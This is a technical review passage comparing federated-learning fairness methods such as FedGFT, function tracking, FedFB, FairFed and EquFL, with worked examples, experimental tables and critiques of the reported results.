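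### The first experiments

Wang and colleagues tested FedGFT on three datasets:

- **Adult** has 48,842 people. A logistic regression model predicts whether a person's income is high or low, and the groups are white and non-white people.
- **COMPAS** has 6,172 defendants. A logistic regression model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and the groups are men and women.
- **CelebA** has 202,599 photographs of faces. A neural network (ResNet18) predicts whether the person is smiling, and the groups are again men and women. Each repetition used 10,000 images for training and 6,000 for testing.

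The researchers split each dataset among ten clients and trained for 20 rounds, with one pass over the local data per round. They randomly drew the share of each combination of group and true outcome that went to each client. One parameter of the draw controls how much the clients differ, and they set it to 0.5 for very different clients, 5 for moderately different ones and 100 for nearly identical ones. They repeated every experiment 20 times.

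The table below compares FedGFT with FedAvg and two other fairness methods. In local reweighing, each client reweights its own records to balance the groups before ordinary training. FairFed combines local fair training with an average that gives more weight to clients whose local gap is close to the global one. Each cell gives the average accuracy in per cent, followed by the global parity gap in percentage points.

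| Dataset and client differences | FedAvg | Local reweighing | FairFed | FedGFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, large | 79.8 / 2.9 | 79.2 / 2.0 | 67.9 / 1.6 | 80.0 / 0.8 |
| Adult, moderate | 81.4 / 4.8 | 81.2 / 2.9 | 78.8 / 2.8 | 80.9 / 0.7 |
| Adult, small | 81.4 / 4.7 | 81.1 / 2.9 | 81.6 / 2.8 | 81.0 / 0.6 |
| COMPAS, large | 57.4 / 4.5 | 57.4 / 3.4 | 57.4 / 3.5 | 56.7 / 1.0 |
| COMPAS, moderate | 65.3 / 5.0 | 64.7 / 4.1 | 64.3 / 3.9 | 64.5 / 0.9 |
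| COMPAS, small | 65.9 / 8.2 | 66.4 / 5.8 | 65.7 / 4.9 | 65.2 / 1.3 |
| CelebA, large | 91.4 / 14.7 | 91.9 / 13.7 | 91.7 / 13.8 | 88.9 / 8.1 |
| CelebA, moderate | 92.0 / 13.6 | 91.8 / 13.8 | 91.9 / 13.8 | 90.7 / 4.9 |
| CelebA, small | 92.0 / 13.6 | 91.9 / 13.8 | 91.4 / 13.7 | 90.8 / 6.4 |

FedGFT had the smallest parity gap in all nine settings. On Adult and COMPAS, the gap fell to 1.3 points or less, and accuracy stayed within a point of FedAvg's. On CelebA, FedGFT reduced the gap by about half to two thirds, while the other two fairness methods barely changed it. FedGFT's remaining gap was at least 4.9 points, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 to 2.5 points. With moderate differences between clients, the error rate rose from 8.0% to 9.3%.

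Wang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible and within two standard errors of the best method, but this understates the loss on CelebA. Their reported standard errors must be standard deviations, which are about 4.5 times as large. One of them, for FairFed's accuracy on Adult, is 19.1 points, and the standard error of a percentage over 20 runs cannot exceed about 11.5 points. The 1.3-point drop on CelebA with moderate differences is then about ten standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance, though the drops on COMPAS could be.

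The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of using global statistics. When clients are nearly identical, small local gaps guarantee a small global gap, so a good local method should do almost as well as a global one. But on Adult with small differences between clients, local reweighing left a gap of 2.9 points, while FedGFT left 0.6. Much of FedGFT's lead there must come from penalising the gap directly, whereas reweighing only adjusts the training data. The experiments did not include a local penalty of the same form, which would have been a more informative comparison.

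FedGFT did not lead on every fairness measure. When the aim was equal opportunity on CelebA, local reweighing left gaps of 1.3, 0.4 and 0.2 points, in order from the most to the least different clients, compared with 1.7, 0.7 and 0.3 for FedGFT.

In further tests on COMPAS, the results hardly changed between 5, 10 and 20 clients, and learning rates (step sizes) from 0.002 to 0.05 worked well. All the federations were simulated and had at most 20 clients, so the experiments are weak evidence of how the method would perform on phones or with the uneven mixes of data at real institutions.

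### Later comparisons

There is little independent evidence on FedGFT because later experiments on the same problem have tended to leave it out. *FedFACT* (2025), which presents a framework for controlling local and global fairness, compared its method with FedAvg and five fairness methods, including FairFed. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) compared its method with four others, including FairFed. Neither paper tested FedGFT. Andrey and colleagues cite the FedGFT paper but did not test the method.

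Rychener and colleagues also omitted FedGFT. They wrote in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, global fairness penalties had not yet been explored in federated learning, although the FedGFT paper, which proposes one, had been public since 2023. FedGFT's objective is still in use. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) starts from the same weighted sum of client losses plus λ times a global fairness term. But the measured results for FedGFT come from the researchers who designed it.

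## Penalising differences between whole score distributions

FedGFT penalises the difference between the groups' average scores, which can be zero even when their approval rates are far apart. A stricter penalty compares the two groups' whole score distributions. Rychener and colleagues developed function tracking to do this in federated learning. In each round, the server sends the clients a small sample of scores instead of a single number.

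### Equal averages, unequal decisions

Suppose every woman has a score of 0.55, while half of the men have a score of 0.2 and the other half 0.9. Both groups average 0.55. At a threshold of 0.5 the model approves all of the women and half of the men, so the parity gap is 0.50. FedGFT would calculate a signed gap of zero from the average scores, so with the squared penalty its constant C would also be zero and the penalty would not affect the clients' training.

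The approval rates at other thresholds show how the averages come to match:

| Threshold | Women approved | Men approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% |

A group's average score equals its approval rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Women's approval rate is 50 percentage points higher than men's at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.55, and men's is 50 points higher between 0.55 and 0.9. The two ranges are equally wide, so the differences cancel. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Retiring ΔDP* (ΔDP is the parity gap) that the difference in average scores can never exceed the average parity gap over all thresholds. In this example, the difference in average scores is 0 and the average parity gap is 0.35.

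Han, Jiang and colleagues trained neural networks on Adult and on a US census dataset about employment, penalising the difference between men's and women's average scores. The averages became almost the same, but the distributions still differed visibly. Federated research still uses this measure. *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* (2026) expresses demographic parity as a limit on the difference between the groups' average outputs, in a test with ten clients.

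Conversely, a penalty on average scores can keep correcting a model whose decisions already satisfy parity. *WassFFed* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the server averages two clients' models and the resulting model approves both groups at the same rate, although the groups' average scores differ.

Scores can also satisfy parity at one threshold and violate it at another. If two women score 0.35 and 0.55 and two men score 0.45 and 0.65, a threshold of 0.5 approves one of each. Raising the threshold to 0.6 approves one man and no women, a gap of 0.50 (Han, Jiang and colleagues, who use this example, give 0.67 by mistake). *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) uses the term "strong demographic parity" to mean that decisions are independent of the sensitive attribute at every threshold. This holds exactly when the groups have the same score distribution.

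Whether an institution needs the stronger standard depends on how it uses the scores. A college may change its threshold each year to match the number of places, and a lender may use the score to set interest rates. In both cases a gap anywhere in the distribution can matter. A lender with one fixed threshold has less to gain, because the stronger standard also removes differences that never affect a decision, which may reduce accuracy.

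### Maximum mean discrepancy

Rychener, Kuhn and Hu measure the distance between the two groups' distributions by the maximum mean discrepancy. It starts from a kernel, K(s, t), a function that assigns a number to any pair of scores and roughly measures how similar they are. Let W and W′ be the scores of two randomly chosen women, M and M′ those of two randomly chosen men, and E the average over all such choices. The squared discrepancy is

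MMD² = E[K(W, W′)] + E[K(M, M′)] − 2 · E[K(W, M)]

In words, it is the average similarity among women's scores, plus the average similarity among men's scores, minus twice the average similarity between a woman's score and a man's. If the groups have the same score distribution, all three averages are equal and the total is zero. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only in that case.

The name comes from an equivalent definition. For a given family of functions of the score, the discrepancy is the largest difference between the two groups' averages of any one function. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, interpret these functions as people's possible preferences over scores. A small discrepancy then means that nobody whose preferences are in the family could expect to do much better in one group than in the other.

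The kernel determines which differences count. With K(s, t) = s · t, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the average scores, which is the squared FedGFT penalty and misses the gap in the example. Another choice is the smaller of the two scores, K(s, t) = min(s, t). For the example it gives:

- **Two women** always have 0.55 as the smaller score, so the average is 0.55.
- **Two men** both score 0.9 a quarter of the time, and otherwise the smaller score is 0.2. The average is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375.
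- **A woman and a man** have 0.55 or 0.2 as the smaller score, equally often, which also averages 0.375.

The squared discrepancy is 0.55 + 0.375 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.175. The table of thresholds gives the same number, since the approval rates differ by 0.5 over a range 0.7 wide, and 0.5² × 0.7 = 0.175. The two agree because this kernel belongs to a class built from the distance between scores, for which the squared discrepancy equals the squared difference in approval rates, added up over all thresholds. Because the differences are squared, a higher approval rate for women at one threshold can no longer cancel a higher rate for men at another.

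Only a discrepancy of zero guarantees parity at every threshold, and a small discrepancy can leave a large parity gap. If every woman scored 0.51 and every man 0.49, the squared discrepancy would be only 0.02, but a threshold of 0.5 would approve all of the women and none of the men.

### Why the square suits gradient training

Training usually uses small random batches, and it is reliable when the batch gradient is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true gradient on average. The squared discrepancy allows unbiased gradients because it consists of averages over pairs of people, and a random selection of pairs estimates each average without bias. The unsquared discrepancy involves a square root, and its batch gradients are generally biased because the average of the square roots of noisy estimates is not the square root of their average.

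Computing the distance between two groups' score distributions directly from a batch gives a biased estimate. Even if the distributions are identical, random samples from them will rarely match exactly, so the measured distance is usually positive when the true distance is zero. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn remove this bias by never pairing a record with itself, which requires at least two people from each group in every batch.

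They also measured how much the bias matters in pooled training. In a regression test, a neural network trained with biased gradients and batches of four records stopped improving after about 500 records, at a high loss. With batches of 50, it improved more slowly at first but was still improving after 4,000 records. With unbiased gradients, small batches gave faster progress and a lower final loss. On a classification dataset with 1,413 training records, batch size strongly affected the accuracy and fairness of the biased method but hardly affected those of the unbiased method.

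### Function tracking

In a federation, the two people in a pair may be customers of different banks, and neither bank can calculate the kernel for them. This is the practical side of the proof that such penalties cannot be split into local ones. Function tracking solves the problem by taking one score of each pair from the client's own records and the other from a shared sample. A round goes as follows:

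1. Clients apply the current shared model to a few of their records and report the scores, separately for each group.
2. The server combines these into a small sample of women's scores and a small sample of men's scores, and sends both to the clients with the model.
3. Each client trains on its prediction loss plus a fairness term that it calculates from the samples and its own records.
4. The server averages the clients' models, and the next round begins with a new sample from the new model.

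To calculate the fairness term, the client first builds a function from the samples. Let u₁, …, uₘ be the women's scores in the sample and v₁, …, vₘ the men's. For any score s,

f(s) = (1/m) Σᵢ K(s, uᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ K(s, vⱼ)

so f(s) is the average similarity of s to the women's sample minus its average similarity to the men's. Client k then minimises

Lₖ(θ) + 2λ · [ (pₖ/p) · (average of f over its women) − (qₖ/q) · (average of f over its men) ]

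The ratios pₖ/p and qₖ/q are the same group-proportion corrections that FedGFT uses. The factor of 2 is there because the model's parameters affect both scores in every pair, while the client varies only one of them. The method's name refers to f, which the server updates as the model changes, much as it does the constant C in FedGFT.

With the kernel min(s, t), the slope of f at a score s is the women's approval rate minus the men's at a threshold of s. In the example, women have the higher approval rate at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.55, so the term raises men's scores in that range toward the women's 0.55. Men have the higher rate between 0.55 and 0.9, so the term lowers men's scores there toward 0.55. FedGFT cannot do this because it pushes every score in a group in the same direction.

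Rychener, Kuhn and Hu proved that the gradient is unbiased at the start of a round. The client's records and the shared sample both reflect the current model at that point, f is correct on average over possible samples, and the group-proportion corrections make the clients' terms sum to the penalty for the whole population.

A single sample may still give an inaccurate estimate. With 50 scores per group and approval rates near 50%, the estimated difference between the groups' rates at a given threshold has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. All clients use the same sample, so averaging their models does not reduce this error within a round. The error averages out only over many rounds, as the server draws new samples.

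After the first local step, the gradient becomes biased because the client's model has changed but the sample has not. The old sample can then cause the same overshoot as FedGFT's outdated constant. For example, if every woman starts the round with a score of 0.4 and every man with 0.6, their scores could meet at 0.5 and then pass each other before the next sample reverses the correction.

The convergence theorem allows for this drift. The resulting error grows only with how far the clients' models move during the round, so sufficiently small steps keep it small. Training then approaches a stationary point of the prediction loss plus the penalty, as it does with FedGFT. The theorem assumes a smooth kernel, but the experiments use one based on the distance between scores, which has a kink where two scores are equal, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

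### The three experiments

The first experiment uses ten artificial clients, and its ideal classifier is both accurate and globally fair. Even a very strong global penalty therefore need not reduce accuracy.

In this experiment, the groups' feature centres swap from one client to the next, so the two groups have the same distribution of features over the whole federation. Any model that uses only these features therefore gives both groups the same distribution of scores, apart from sampling noise, whether or not it was trained with a penalty. The experiment shows that function tracking does no harm where a local penalty does, but it provides little evidence of how well the method closes a large global gap.

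The other two experiments used real data. In one, the records describe 1,994 US communities, and each state is a client. This division is more natural than a random one, but parity here compares groups of places rather than groups of people. States average only about 40 communities. Even with equal numbers from both groups, the local gap in a state of that size would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points at approval rates near 50%. A sample from all states is a better guide than such small local samples.

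The third experiment used COMPAS and split defendants among clients by age. This is more realistic than the random split in the FedGFT experiments, because institutions often serve different kinds of people.

FairFed matched function tracking in some comparisons, and strong penalties sometimes made function tracking worse. A plausible explanation for the second result is that the penalty strength λ multiplies the noise from the small sample and the drift during local training along with the correction. At a high λ, these errors can outweigh the prediction loss, which would otherwise limit how far they move the model.

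### What the extra information costs

In FedGFT, each client sends and receives one extra number per round. With function tracking, the amount of extra communication depends on the sample size. If the server uses 50 scores from each of two groups, every client receives 100 numbers instead of one, and the clients together report 100 scores. As with FedGFT, clients must wait for this exchange before they can train.

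For most neural networks, sending a sample of scores adds little communication. The network in the 2026 paper on constrained federated optimisation has 6,529 parameters, so 100 scores would add about 1.5% to what the server sends. A logistic regression model with ten features has 11 parameters, so the same sample would be about nine times as large as the model. Even then, a bank's computer network could easily handle 100 numbers. The more important difference is that FedGFT's clients report totals, while a sample contains individual people's scores. Clients can add noise to these scores, which has the same effect on the penalty as changing the kernel.

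*Group Fair Federated Learning via Stochastic Kernel Regularization* (Arif et al., 2025) also uses a kernel-based penalty. It reduces communication by using random features, a standard way to approximate a kernel by representing each score as a short list of numbers. A time-delayed version of the method needs fewer exchanges between the server and the clients.

Clients can also describe a distribution with counts. In WassFFed, each client divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and reports how many scores from each group fall into each bin. With ten bins and two groups, a client sends only 20 counts, and the server can add counts from different clients together, as it can in FedGFT. The server combines the histograms and calculates their Wasserstein barycentre, the compromise distribution that requires the least total movement of scores from the groups' distributions. It then sends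 each client the barycentre and a plan for moving each group's scores toward it, and the client adds the remaining distance to its training loss.

Han, Zhang and colleagues compared WassFFed with a version in which each client calculates its own barycentre and the server only averages the models. They used four clients and four groups (white and non-white men and women). The table gives the average accuracy over five runs (per cent), followed by the largest parity gap between any two groups (percentage points), for the setting in which the clients differed most.

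| Dataset | FedAvg | Local barycentres | WassFFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.2 / 21.3 | 80.6 / 10.1 | 81.4 / 9.4 |
| COMPAS | 68.6 / 30.1 | 64.9 / 22.0 | 63.4 / 12.4 |
| CelebA | 89.5 / 25.1 | 87.9 / 19.7 | 87.1 / 13.1 |

Combining the histograms at the server reduced the gap by a further 7 to 10 points on COMPAS and CelebA, and accuracy fell by about one point. It made little difference to the gap on Adult. These gaps cannot be compared with FedGFT's, which are between two groups, and Han, Zhang and colleagues did not test FedGFT.

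WassFFed also aims for more than global parity, because it pulls the scores of each group at each client toward the same barycentre. In the admissions example, it would push both departments toward the same admission rate, even if one has much stronger applicants. Function tracking compares only the combined distributions, so the departments can differ as long as women and men have the same distribution overall.

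## Reweighting groups and clients

FedGFT and function tracking add a term to the prediction loss. Other methods instead change how much each record or client counts in that loss. If a lending model approves too few women, the federation can increase the training loss for rejecting women who would repay. It can also give more weight to banks whose updates narrow the global gap.

### Weights on groups and outcomes

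Zeng and colleagues built FedFB (Federated Fair Batch) from FairBatch, a method for pooled training that Roh, Lee and colleagues published in 2021. FedFB sorts records by group and true outcome, and the clients minimise

Σₐ [ wₐ · Lₐ⁰ + (2sₐ − wₐ) · Lₐ¹ ]

where sₐ is group a's proportion of all the data. Lₐ⁰ is the total loss on the group's records with an unfavourable true outcome, divided by the number of people in the group, and Lₐ¹ is the same quantity for the favourable outcome. The server chooses each weight wₐ between 0 and 2sₐ. If wₐ = sₐ for every group, the expression is the ordinary average loss. A higher wₐ makes it costlier to approve members of the group who would default and cheaper to reject those who would repay, so the group's approval rate tends to fall.

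The weights work much like a separate threshold for each group. Suppose the model uses the sensitive attribute and minimises the log loss, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. Its best score for a person is then above 0.5 exactly when that person's probability of a favourable outcome is above wₐ / (2sₐ). This threshold is 0.5 in ordinary training. When wₐ = 0, the threshold is 0 and the model approves everyone. When wₐ = 2sₐ, it is 1 and the model approves no one.

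To set the weights, the server needs to know which groups the model favours. One group serves as the reference, group 0, and the server compares every other group with it:

Fₐ = (Lₐ⁰ − Lₐ¹ − uₐ) − (L₀⁰ − L₀¹ − u₀)

Here uₐ is the share of group a whose true outcome is unfavourable. Fₐ is a different quantity from the Fₖ that FedGFT's clients report. Under the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, Lₐ⁰ is the share of the group that the model wrongly approves and Lₐ¹ is the share that it wrongly rejects. The group's approval rate is then 1 − uₐ + Lₐ⁰ − Lₐ¹. Fₐ is therefore group a's approval rate minus the reference group's, and demographic parity holds exactly when every Fₐ is zero.

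The earlier loan example, with 600 men and 400 women, gives these shares:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would not repay (u) | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Wrongly approved (L⁰) | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Wrongly rejected (L¹) | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Approval rate | 0.50 | 0.30 |

With men as the reference group, F for women is (0.03 − 0.09 − 0.64) − (0.05 − 0.15 − 0.40) = −0.20, which is the signed parity gap. However, training needs a smooth loss, and Fₐ then only approximates the gap.

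Fₐ is a sum over records, so each client can compute its own part. The clients send these parts along with their updated models, and secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, lets the server see only the totals. Like FedGFT, FedFB needs the size of each group across the whole federation, so the clients must report their group counts once before training starts. After that, FedFB avoids the exchange that FedGFT's clients wait for in every round. FedFB still worked well when Zeng and colleagues limited the extra messages to 10 bits.

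The server then moves the weight of every group except the reference group in the direction of its Fₐ, and moves the reference group's weight by the negative of the sum of those changes. It scales the whole change to a fixed step size. With a step of 0.05 in the loan example, the women's weight falls from 0.400 to 0.365 and the men's rises from 0.600 to 0.635. The approval threshold is now a 46% chance of repaying for women and 53% for men.

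With only two groups, the scaling cancels the size of the gap, so the weights move by 0.035 whether the gap is 20 points or 0.2. Near parity, they step back and forth across it, and a smaller step size reduces these swings. The limits of 0 and 2sₐ also prevent negative weights, which Andrey and colleagues suspected had caused Fed-FairGrad to fail.

Zeng and colleagues proved that, for two groups, the weights converge to the values that minimize the squared Fₐ, though this minimum may be above zero. The proof assumes that the number of training rounds between weight updates keeps growing.

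### How well FedFB works

Zeng and colleagues tested FedFB on artificial data and three real datasets, using a neural network with four hidden units. They divided Adult between two clients, COMPAS between two clients by age, and Bank, a set of marketing records, among three clients by loan decision. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs (per cent), followed by the parity gap (percentage points).

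| Dataset | FedAvg | Separate fair models | Local fair training | FedFB | Pooled fair training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 88.6 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 24.8 | 82.3 / 30.5 | 72.5 / 5.1 | 72.6 / 2.8 |
| Adult | 82.9 / 15.3 | 82.5 / 3.4 | 80.1 / 12.3 | 80.4 / 2.8 | 81.4 / 1.0 |
| COMPAS | 65.5 / 16.7 | 62.0 / 8.8 | 59.5 / 5.9 | 60.6 / 8.6 | 61.6 / 3.6 |
| Bank | 89.8 / 2.6 | 89.2 / 1.4 | 89.3 / 1.7 | 88.3 / 0.0 | 88.3 / 0.0 |

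These gaps are not comparable with those in the FedGFT experiments because Zeng and colleagues measured the largest difference between any group's approval rate and the overall rate. In the loan example, the overall rate is 42%, so their measure would be 12 points, although women's and men's rates differ by 20 points.

FedFB did best on Adult, where it cut the gap from 15.3 to 2.8 points for a 2.5-point loss of accuracy. Local fair training had a larger gap and lower accuracy, consistent with the theory that ranks it below pooled training. On COMPAS, FedFB was about a point more accurate than local fair training but left a larger gap (8.6 points against 5.9). Pooled training had the smallest gap and the highest accuracy of the three, so FedFB did not match it.

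On Bank, FedFB and pooled fair training both have an accuracy of 88.3% and no gap, but this result is probably trivial. In the data, 88.3% of customers turned down the bank's offer, so a model that predicts refusal for everyone would have the same accuracy and no gap.

In another test on artificial data, FedFB's gap was 5.8 points when the clients differed little, 5.1 when they differed moderately and 1.3 when they differed most. Its accuracy was lowest, at 66.9%, when the clients were most similar, so differences between clients do not explain why it was still less accurate than pooled training, which reached 72.6%.

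### Weights that protect the worst-off group

Group weights can also serve a different aim, which is to make the highest group loss as low as possible. *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called FedMinMax. Each record in group *a* has the weight μₐ / sₐ, where sₐ is again the group's proportion of all the data and μₐ is its share of the total weight. Training starts with μₐ = sₐ, so every record counts equally. The clients report their average loss for each group along with their models, and the server shifts weight toward the groups with higher losses.

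Suppose women are 40% of the data and have an average loss of 0.5, while men are 60% and have an average loss of 0.4. With a step size of 1, the server adds the losses to the shares, which gives 0.9 and 1.0. It then subtracts 0.45 from each so that they add up to 1 again, which gives new shares of 0.45 and 0.55. Each woman's record now has a weight of 0.45 / 0.40 = 1.125, and each man's has a weight of 0.55 / 0.60 ≈ 0.917. Because every client takes one gradient step per round on all its data, the method gives exactly the same model as its pooled version.

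Papadaki and colleagues argue that forcing equal results across groups makes the model worse for the groups it serves best. Their method worsens a group's results only when this helps the worst-off group, an approach they consider suitable for healthcare and finance.

A low loss in every group does not ensure parity, though. In the loan example, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would have no loss in either group, so FedMinMax would have nothing to correct. That model would approve 60% of the men and 36% of the women, a parity gap of 24 points, compared with 20 for the imperfect model.

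The experiments with FedMinMax do support one feature it shares with FedFB, which is that each group has a single weight across the whole federation. Papadaki and colleagues compared this with giving each client its own weight for each group, using two image datasets with the ten types of object as the groups. With 40 clients that each held every group, the worst group's loss on pictures of clothing was 0.307 with shared weights and 0.346 with separate ones. On photographs, it was 0.351 with shared weights and 0.381 with separate ones. With ten clients, the differences were less than 0.01. When there are more clients, each has fewer records per group, so local estimates are noisier.

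### Resampling rare groups at each client

A client can also change the weights by changing its data. *Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces FedIDA for medical data, in which some combinations of group and outcome are rare. Each client brings every combination it holds to the same target number of records. It randomly samples from the common combinations and adds synthetic records to the rare ones, which it creates by adding a little random noise to real records.

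If a client has 500 men and 20 women who would repay, and the target is 100 records for each group, it keeps 100 of the men's records and creates 80 synthetic records for women. Each of the 20 women's records then has 25 times the influence of each of the 500 men's. Resampling also gives every group the same share of favourable outcomes, so the model has less reason to score the groups differently. But a client cannot create records for a group missing from its data, and resampling uses no information about other clients' data.

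FedIDA adds a local penalty on the difference in scores between members of different groups who have the same true outcome. This penalty is closer to equal opportunity than to demographic parity. The published formula leaves the differences signed, so they can cancel out, whereas the pooled method it follows squares their total.

Wu and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of their method on records of 7,425 patients with cardiac arrest, divided among four clients by age and race. Each group is a combination of race and gender. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, and random guessing gives 0.5.

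| Training | AUROC | Average local parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.885 | 17.4 |
| Resampling only | 0.874 | 16.1 |
| Penalty only, λ = 3 | 0.851 | 13.9 |
| Both, λ = 3 | 0.847 | 13.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the penalty, and resampling adds only 0.4 points. These figures are averages of the clients' local gaps. The global gap could be quite different because the clients have different racial mixes.

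Wu and colleagues also present a theorem on the fairness gain from resampling. The theorem compares a fixed model's fairness on the original and resampled data, and it assumes the expected improvement. It does not show that training on resampled data produces a fairer model.

### Weights on clients

Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, change the weights that the server gives to the clients' models. Each client first applies any local fairness method it likes, and different clients can use different ones. The server starts with FedAvg's weights. In every round it then shifts weight toward clients whose local gap is close to the global gap. The new weight of client k is

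ωₖ(new) = ωₖ(old) − b · (Δₖ − average Δ)

where Δₖ is the distance between the client's signed local gap and the signed global gap, and b sets how quickly the weights change. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. At b = 0, the averaging is the same as in FedAvg.

The table shows one round for the three banks from the first section, with a global gap of −0.10 (the model favours men) and b = 0.2. The average distance is 0.107.

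| Bank | Old weight | Local gap | Distance from global gap | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.600 | −0.12 | 0.02 | 0.617 |
| Middle | 0.300 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.311 |
| Smallest | 0.100 | +0.15 | 0.25 | 0.071 |

The model favours women at the smallest bank. That bank's local training would lower women's scores and widen the global gap, so it makes sense to reduce its weight. But the reductions add up over the rounds, and the published rule sets no lower limit on the weight. If the gaps stayed the same, the smallest bank's weight would fall below zero in the fourth round, and the server would subtract its model from the average. At b = 1, the value used in most of the experiments, this would happen in the first round.

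FairFed can fail when no client's data resemble the whole. In the admissions example, both departments have a local gap of 0 and the college has a gap of −0.48. Each department's gap is therefore 0.48 away from the college's, so both distances equal the average and the weights never change. The departments' local methods have no gap to correct, so the college's gap remains. In general, the server can only combine the directions in which the clients' own training moves the model. If none of these directions narrows the global gap, a weighted average of them will not either.

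For a client with only one group, FairFed replaces the distance between the client's fairness gap and the overall gap with the difference between the client's accuracy and the overall accuracy. This difference doesn't measure approval rates. FairFed still helped in a test on Adult in which every client had only men or only women, reducing the equal-opportunity gap by 27% compared with FedAvg. Weighting the records by group and outcome counts from the whole federation reduced it by 15%.

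Results for demographic parity are mixed, partly because Ezzeldin and colleagues tuned all the methods for equal opportunity. On Adult, when the clients differed most, the parity gap was 17.6 points for FedAvg, 10.7 for the best purely local method and 9.3 for FedFB. FairFed's gap was 11.6 to 12.3, depending on its local method. On COMPAS, FairFed's gap was 11.2 and 12.9 points with two local methods but only 1.8 with a third, which removes the link between the features and the sensitive attribute. With that third method and nearly identical clients on Adult, FairFed's gap was 18.5 points, slightly above FedAvg's. The local method thus mattered more than the weights. In a separate test, FairFed did better than local reweighing with ordinary averaging only when at least 40% of the clients used local reweighing.

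Ezzeldin and colleagues also tested FairFed on two datasets with natural divisions:

- **US census data.** The 51 clients were the 50 states and Puerto Rico, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The share of white people ranged from 26% in Hawaii to 96% in Vermont. The parity gap between white and non-white people was 10.2 points with FedAvg, 10.6 with local reweighing and 8.9 with FairFed, and accuracy stayed at about 80%.
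- **Hospital nurses.** The three clients were occupational groups, and the model predicted daily stress from wearable sensors. FairFed cut the parity gap between women and men from 16.6 points to 0.4. Its accuracy was 55.6%, though, and a model that always predicted "not stressed" would be right about 53% of the time.

Later papers have often used FairFed as a baseline, with varying results. Its fairness gap was larger than FedGFT's in all nine of Wang and colleagues' settings, but Rychener and colleagues found that it sometimes matched function tracking. Zeng and colleagues found that FedFB balanced accuracy and parity better than FairFed.

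### A correction at the server

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Server Steps In*, leave both the clients' training and their weights unchanged. Their method, EquFL, makes the correction at the server, in three steps:

1. During the first half of training, the server stores the shared model after every round.
2. It then creates a synthetic dataset, in the main experiments 1,000 records, by adjusting the records until training on them moves the model from one stored version to a later one. The synthetic data thus imitate the effect of the clients' real data.
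3. In every later round, the server calculates which change to the model would reduce unfairness on the synthetic data, and adds it to the clients' average update. A parameter, γ, sets the size of the correction.

The synthetic records need a sensitive attribute, which EquFL includes among the model's input features. A federation that keeps sex or race out of the model therefore could not use the method as described. For demographic parity, the correction reduces the difference between the groups' average losses, but equal losses do not guarantee equal approval rates, as the perfect lending model shows.

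Yu and colleagues compared the methods on four prediction tasks from US census data, again with 51 clients. As a control, they also had the server add normally distributed noise instead of a calculated update. The table gives the parity gaps in percentage points.

| Method | Income, by sex | Employment, by sex | Health, by sex | Income, by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 9.3 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 20.8 |
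| FairFed | 8.4 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 21.8 |
| FedFB | 5.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 19.7 |
| Random update | 8.1 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 26.8 |
| EquFL | 2.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 18.6 |

EquFL had the smallest gap in every task, but its advantage was substantial only for income by sex, where it reduced the gap by 71.5%. The paper's text misattributes this figure to income by race, where the gap fell by only about 10%. EquFL also lost the most accuracy on income by sex, falling to 70.4% from 74.9% with FedAvg. FedFB reduced the gap about half as much, with an accuracy of 74.2%. For employment and health, the random update did almost as well as EquFL, so EquFL's small improvements on those tasks are weak evidence for the method. FairFed increased the gap in three of the four tasks, and its accuracy for employment was 60.4%, against 71.0% for FedAvg.

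A local fairness penalty only reduced the gap for income by sex from 9.3 to 8.7 points. Yu and colleagues did not test a global penalty such as FedGFT's.

They also proved that EquFL converges to the best model that FedAvg could reach, and presented this as a guarantee of accuracy. But that model can have a large parity gap. The proof assumes that the correction shrinks toward zero over time, while the experiments kept γ at 1, so the theorem does not apply to the models in the table.

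### Reweighting compared with a penalty

FedFB and FedGFT can lead to similar decisions because both set different thresholds for the groups. With the log loss and a model that uses the sensitive attribute, FedGFT's added term moves the threshold for women from 0.5 to 0.5 + λC/(4p), where p is the women's share of the data. In the admissions example, C is −0.96 and p is 0.5, so λ = 0.1 would lower the women's threshold to 0.452 and raise the men's to 0.548.

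With a squared penalty, FedGFT's constant shrinks as the gap closes, and the thresholds move back toward 0.5 until the prediction loss and the penalty balance, at a point set by λ. FedFB's weights instead keep their values when the gap reaches zero, so the method aims for exact parity and has no setting for how much accuracy to give up. A federation using FedFB that would accept a gap of five points could have the server stop changing the weights once the gap is that small.

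| Method | Extra information from each client per round | Main setting for the trade-off | What loses influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedGFT | One number | λ | Nothing |
| FedFB | Its part of each Fₐ | None | Records in down-weighted combinations of group and outcome |
| FairFed | Its parts of the global gap and accuracy, and its distance from the global gap | b and the local method's settings | Clients with unusual local gaps |
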